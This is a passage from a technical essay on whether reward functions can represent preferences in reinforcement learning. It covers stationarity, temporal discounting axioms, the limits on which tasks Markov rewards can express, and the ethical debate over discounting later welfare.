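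One can still describe this agent with rewards by defining the reward for each step as how much that step changes the utility of the history. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the reward hypothesis becomes trivially true. But the reward for a step then depends on everything that came before it, whereas in an MDP it may depend only on the current state and action.

### Stationarity

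The link between today's reward and tomorrow's needs an axiom about time. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences between programmes of consumption over an infinite future, with no uncertainty. His central condition is stationarity. If two programmes begin with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else forward doesn't change which is better. An agent that prefers the rewards 0, 2, 2, 2, … to 1, 1, 1, 1, … must therefore also prefer 1, 0, 2, 2, 2, … to 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

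Koopmans showed that stationarity and a few other conditions, including continuity, imply impatience for broad classes of programmes. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, economists wanted such a derivation because everybody seems to be impatient to some degree, and calling impatience "just a preference", like a taste in toothpaste, does not explain why.

Stationarity alone doesn't produce a discounted sum. The agent that multiplies a positive future total by 0.8 and a negative one by 0.9 satisfies stationarity, because a better future always makes its present total higher. But it values an extra reward at the next step at 0.8 or 0.9 of an extra reward now, depending on whether the future total is positive or negative, while in a discounted sum that fraction is always γ.

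An agent can also violate stationarity without changing its mind. Take the agent in A whose weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405 and so on. It values staying once before going at 9.1, and going immediately at 9. If both plans start one step later, their values are 7.74 and 8.1, so the ranking reverses and stationarity fails. But all four values reflect the agent's preferences at one moment, and an agent that keeps its original weights never reverses a decision.

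*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* separates stationarity from two other conditions, consistency and invariance. Consistency means that the ranking of dated outcomes stays the same as time passes. Invariance means that the ranking stays the same when the outcomes and the moment of evaluation shift by the same amount. Any two of the three conditions imply the third. An agent that restarts its weights at every step satisfies invariance but not stationarity, so it violates consistency.

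### A theorem about rewards

Bowling and colleagues combine time and risk. In their setting, a step is an observation followed by an action, and a history is a finite sequence of steps. The agent has preferences over lotteries between such histories, and these preferences are defined without reference to any environment. The environment only limits which lotteries the agent can bring about.

Two assumptions connect these preferences to policies. The first is that an agent likes policy A at least as much as policy B if, for every large enough n, it likes A's lottery over n-step histories at least as much as B's. The second is that rewards rank policies in the same way, with A at least as high as B if, for every large enough n, A's expected discounted sum of the first n rewards is at least as high as B's.

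This comparison can separate policies whose infinite sums are equal. In the two-room example with γ = 0.5, stay-stay and go-stay are both worth 2 from A, but after n steps stay-stay is ahead by 2 × 0.5ⁿ, so it ranks higher under the assumptions of Bowling and colleagues. Other pairs may remain unranked because the policy in the lead keeps changing as n grows.

The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, assigns each possible step t a discount γ(t) from 0 to 1. Putting t in front of two histories has to multiply the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ(t). A ranking contains no direct measure of strength, so the axiom uses lotteries instead. For any histories g and h, the agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

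- t followed by g with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise h
- t followed by h with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise g

Suppose the discount is 0.9, t is going from A to B, g is returning from B once, and h is staying in B once. The probabilities are then 10/19 and 9/19.

| History with probability 10/19 | Utility | History with probability 9/19 | Utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
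| go, then return | 2.7 | stay in B | 2 | 2.37 |
| go, then stay | 1.8 | return | 3 | 2.37 |

Returning is worth 1 more than staying if it happens immediately, but only 0.9 more after a delay. The delayed histories are more likely, and their higher probability exactly offsets the smaller gain.

Together with the four earlier axioms, temporal γ-indifference holds if and only if there are rewards r(t) such that

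u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The proof is short. We set the utility of the empty history to 0 and write r(t) for the utility of the one-step history t. If g is the empty history, indifference between the two lotteries means that u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), after multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t). Applying this formula repeatedly turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum.

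The rewards are unique except for their scale. Their zero point is fixed because adding a constant to every reward can change how the agent ranks histories of different lengths.

The discounts may differ from step to step. A discount of 0 marks the end of an episode, and discounts of 1 throughout lead to total or average reward. A reasonable agent, such as the breakable agent whose chance of survival depends on the room, may reject the extra premise that every step has the same γ below 1. If every discount is at most some number below 1, one stationary policy is still best from every start state, because the Bellman operator still shrinks distances between value functions by at least that factor.

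Bowling and colleagues also show that a simpler condition, memorylessness, can almost replace the new axiom. It requires that putting the same step in front of two lotteries never changes their ranking, and it leads to the same formula except that discounts may exceed 1. Memorylessness is essentially stationarity for lotteries, but it implies more than stationarity does without risk. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in scale and zero point, so adding a step can only multiply the utility of what follows by γ(t) and add r(t). This rules out an agent that discounts gains and losses at different rates.

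### Counting, variety and unused instructions

Suppose somebody wants a bell to ring exactly once. Ringing it is better than waiting if it hasn't rung yet, and worse if it has. Putting a ring in front of both options therefore reverses their ranking, which breaks memorylessness. No choice of rewards can produce this reversal, because the formula makes the difference between "ring, ring" and "ring, wait" equal to a non-negative discount times the difference between "ring" and "wait".

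A preference for variety also breaks this condition, though it doesn't seem irrational. In an example from *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, someone prefers fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables, but never wants fish twice in a row. Adding a meal of fish to the start of both menus reverses the preference, because the first menu would then repeat fish. The example assumes that the repeated fish would taste just as good, so the preference is about the pattern of meals and not the enjoyment of each one.

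Some people also prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same good and bad years. If a year's reward doesn't depend on when it comes, using the same discount of at most 1 every year can't favour the improving life. Varying the discount can favour it, for example if a good year reduces the weight of everything after it and a bad year doesn't.

Other preferences conflict with Bowling and colleagues' assumption about policies. A cautious designer might prefer go-stay to stay-stay for an agent that starts in B, because stay-stay contains a poor instruction for A. But both policies produce the same histories from B, so under the assumption they are equally good. The designer can express the concern by giving the agent some chance of starting in A.

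### Tasks that rewards can't express

A designer may have a list of acceptable policies instead of preferences between histories. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines when rewards can express such a list. It considers stationary deterministic policies in a finite environment with a given start state and discount factor. Rewards express the list if every policy on it has the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower value.

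The choice of start state rules out some lists of acceptable policies. If the agent starts in B, no rewards can make go-stay the only acceptable policy, because stay-stay behaves identically from there. If the definition required acceptable policies to be best from both rooms, the original rewards would be enough.

Another failure can arise even if the agent visits every state. Suppose the agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and presses a red or a green button in each. The designer wants it to press red in one room and green in the other, but doesn't mind which colour it presses in which room. The policies red-green and green-red are therefore acceptable, while red-red and green-green are not.

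The agent's choices don't affect where it goes, so the value of each policy is the sum of a contribution from each room. The two acceptable policies together contain the same four contributions as the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have equal total value, so if both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, both unacceptable ones do too.

Abel and colleagues also try a looser definition, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. This definition doesn't help here, because the acceptable pair would need a higher total value than the unacceptable pair, which it can't have. It does help if green-green is the only unacceptable policy, since a small penalty for each green button makes that policy the worst of the four.

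*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows when a set of policies can be exactly the optimal policies for some reward function. Each state must have at least one permitted action, and the set must consist of all policies that use only permitted actions. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for others then makes these the optimal policies. The condition is also necessary, because all optimal policies share the same optimal values and therefore the same best actions.

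A single policy can be best from every start state because the agent can combine the best action in one state with the best action in another. For the same reason, rewards can't express a task in which the actions have to match across states, such as "always go in the same direction". They also can't make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because if that mix is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

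These failures also occur outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random lists of policies for each setting they tested, usually with four states and three actions, and found that rewards could not express all of the lists in nearly every setting. The proportion that rewards could express fell as the policies on a list became more varied, though they warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

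Their algorithm quickly decides whether suitable rewards exist, and finds them if they do. It calculates the discounted visit frequencies of each acceptable policy and of each policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It then uses a linear programme to search for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal values and all the others lower values.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know how the world works before she can express her goal as rewards, even though the goal and the world are specified separately in an MDP.

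*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) considers using several rewards at once in the two-button problem. One reward could count red presses and another green ones, both discounted with γ = 0.9. Each acceptable policy has totals of 5.26 for one colour and 4.74 for the other, while the unacceptable ones have 10 and 0. Requiring a total of at least 4.7 for each colour selects the acceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues point out that using several rewards is more expressive but breaks at least one axiom.

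### A larger state

The usual reply is that the state was too small. If the agent's state includes the colour it pressed last, a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour expresses the task. The bell example needs a state that records whether the bell has rung never, once or more than once, and the diner example needs one that records the last meal. Rewards on the larger state are Markovian again, so one stationary policy is best from every state.

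The designer can keep the extra memory herself and send the agent only the rewards. But the agent also needs some memory, because acting well depends on whether the bell has rung.

These examples need little memory, but recording 20 yes-or-no facts about the past would turn each original state into 1,048,576 states. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on unrestricted histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

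Enlarging the state doesn't fix every problem with this objective. If preferences violate independence or continuity, no utility function represents them, even one defined over complete histories. A larger state also doesn't make equal odds uniquely optimal in rock, paper, scissors, because the value of a random choice is still the average of its options' values.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest sufficient memory from the preferences, for problems with a fixed last step. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, each future plan is as good after one as after the other, and all three conditions still hold after any further step that is the same for both. In the bell example, ten steps of ringing or waiting give 1,024 histories, which this rule would merge into three classes: no rings, one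 ring and more than one.

### Changing the axioms

Haskell also gives up the discounted sum and the expected value. One function condenses the uncertain utilities of the future into a single number, and another combines this number with current consumption. Both may depend on the past, so an agent can, for example, become more cautious after a loss. He keeps dynamic consistency, so the agent can still work backwards from the last step. Dynamic consistency means that if one plan is at least as good as another after every possible next state, it must be at least as good now.

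Learning systems often choose actions at random even when a deterministic policy is optimal under the theory. A popular rule gives an action with value Q a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a larger β shifts more probability to actions with higher values. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives this rule by applying the independence axiom only to chance events in the environment and using different axioms for the agent's own choices.

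Suppose that β is 1 and a state's only action is worth 10. If the agent gains a second action worth 9, it takes the worse one 27% of the time. Independence would require the state's value to be the weighted average, 9.73, so the extra option would make the agent worse off. Pitis instead requires that improving an option never lowers the state's value and that better actions are more likely. Pitis also requires that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depend only on the gap between their values, and that an action's probability depend only on how much value the state would lose without it.

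In problems with at least three actions, these conditions lead to a new formula for the value of a state:

V = (1/β) ln(sum of exp(βQ) over all actions)

The formula gives 10.31 in the example, which is 0.58 above the average. This difference is the entropy of the agent's choice divided by β, where entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities. Pitis interprets the difference as the value of being able to choose instead of having the same lottery imposed. With discounts below 1, the equations for all states have exactly one solution for each β, so the agent uses the same randomised rule whatever its start state.

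Pitis acknowledges that the condition on lost value is a strong assumption and that his axioms are unsuitable when actions are similar or redundant. For example, adding an exact copy of the action worth 10 would raise the state's value from 10 to 10.69, whereas in the ordinary theory a duplicate action never changes a state's value.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) focus on the assumptions that connect rewards to preferences. They compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences over behaviour to its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they lead to the same preferences. On this view, comparing policies by what they eventually produce is only one way to interpret rewards. They point to recent work on goals such as keeping a total within a given range, which requires the agent to track the total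 so far.

Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 result. They write that every finite environment has a list of acceptable policies that rewards can't express, but the original theorem claims this only for some environments. The stronger claim fails when there is only one state, because a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest can then express any list.

### Discounting later welfare

An agent's preferences may satisfy all the axioms and still be the wrong preferences. In 1928, the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later utility "ethically indefensible", as *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* recounts. He was objecting to what economists call pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight merely because it comes later. If a step is one year and γ is 0.97, suffering a century from now counts about one twentieth as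 much as the same suffering today.

One reply is that the future may never arrive. If γ is the probability of surviving each step, the agent discounts for risk and not for time itself. Philosophers who believe that timing has no importance of its own can accept this. But it justifies only as much discounting as there is risk. A yearly factor of 0.97 would imply that the world will last about 33 years on average, and few people who use such a factor believe that.

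Another reply is that without discounting, the total over an endless run may be infinite. Koopmans' theorem strengthens this reply, because anyone who rejects impatience has to give up one of his conditions. Comparing policies over longer and longer runs, as Bowling and colleagues do, avoids infinite totals even with γ = 1. Go-stay then ranks above stay-stay from A, because its total is higher over every run longer than two steps.

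But this comparison leaves some policies unranked. If the agent starts in A and follows go-return, its running totals are 0, 3, 3, 6, 6, 9. If it stays in A once before following go-return, they are 1, 1, 4, 4, 7, 7, and both patterns continue. Each plan is ahead half the time, so neither ranks higher. An undiscounted objective may therefore have to leave some choices open. That is a practical reason to discount, but it doesn't show that later welfare matters less.

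A third reply is that the formula was never an ethical principle. Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1937, assumed a constant rate for simplicity. He wrote that the idea of such work influencing ethical judgements of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists". This answers Ramsey's objection as long as economists use the formula only to describe behaviour. The objection still applies to a government or a designer who uses the formula to decide what to do, because choosing γ then means choosing how much later outcomes count.

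Economists nevertheless came to regard exponential discounting, in which the weights are powers of a single γ, as the rational standard, mainly because it avoids preference reversals. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives another argument for it, from the principle that timing doesn't matter in itself. If a person's ranking of outcomes depends neither on when she makes the judgement nor on the calendar date, consistency and invariance both hold, and stationarity follows. Both premises can be disputed, since people can have good reasons to change their preferences, and dates such as birthdays can matter.

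This argument supports using powers of γ as weights but doesn't determine γ, which could even be 1. Ruling out every value except 1 requires a stricter form of neutrality, in which the delay between two outcomes doesn't matter either. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would then have to prefer the red car even if it arrived in a hundred years and the blue one arrived today. Ramsey's objection concerns how quickly the weights fall, so an argument that they should be powers of γ can't answer it.
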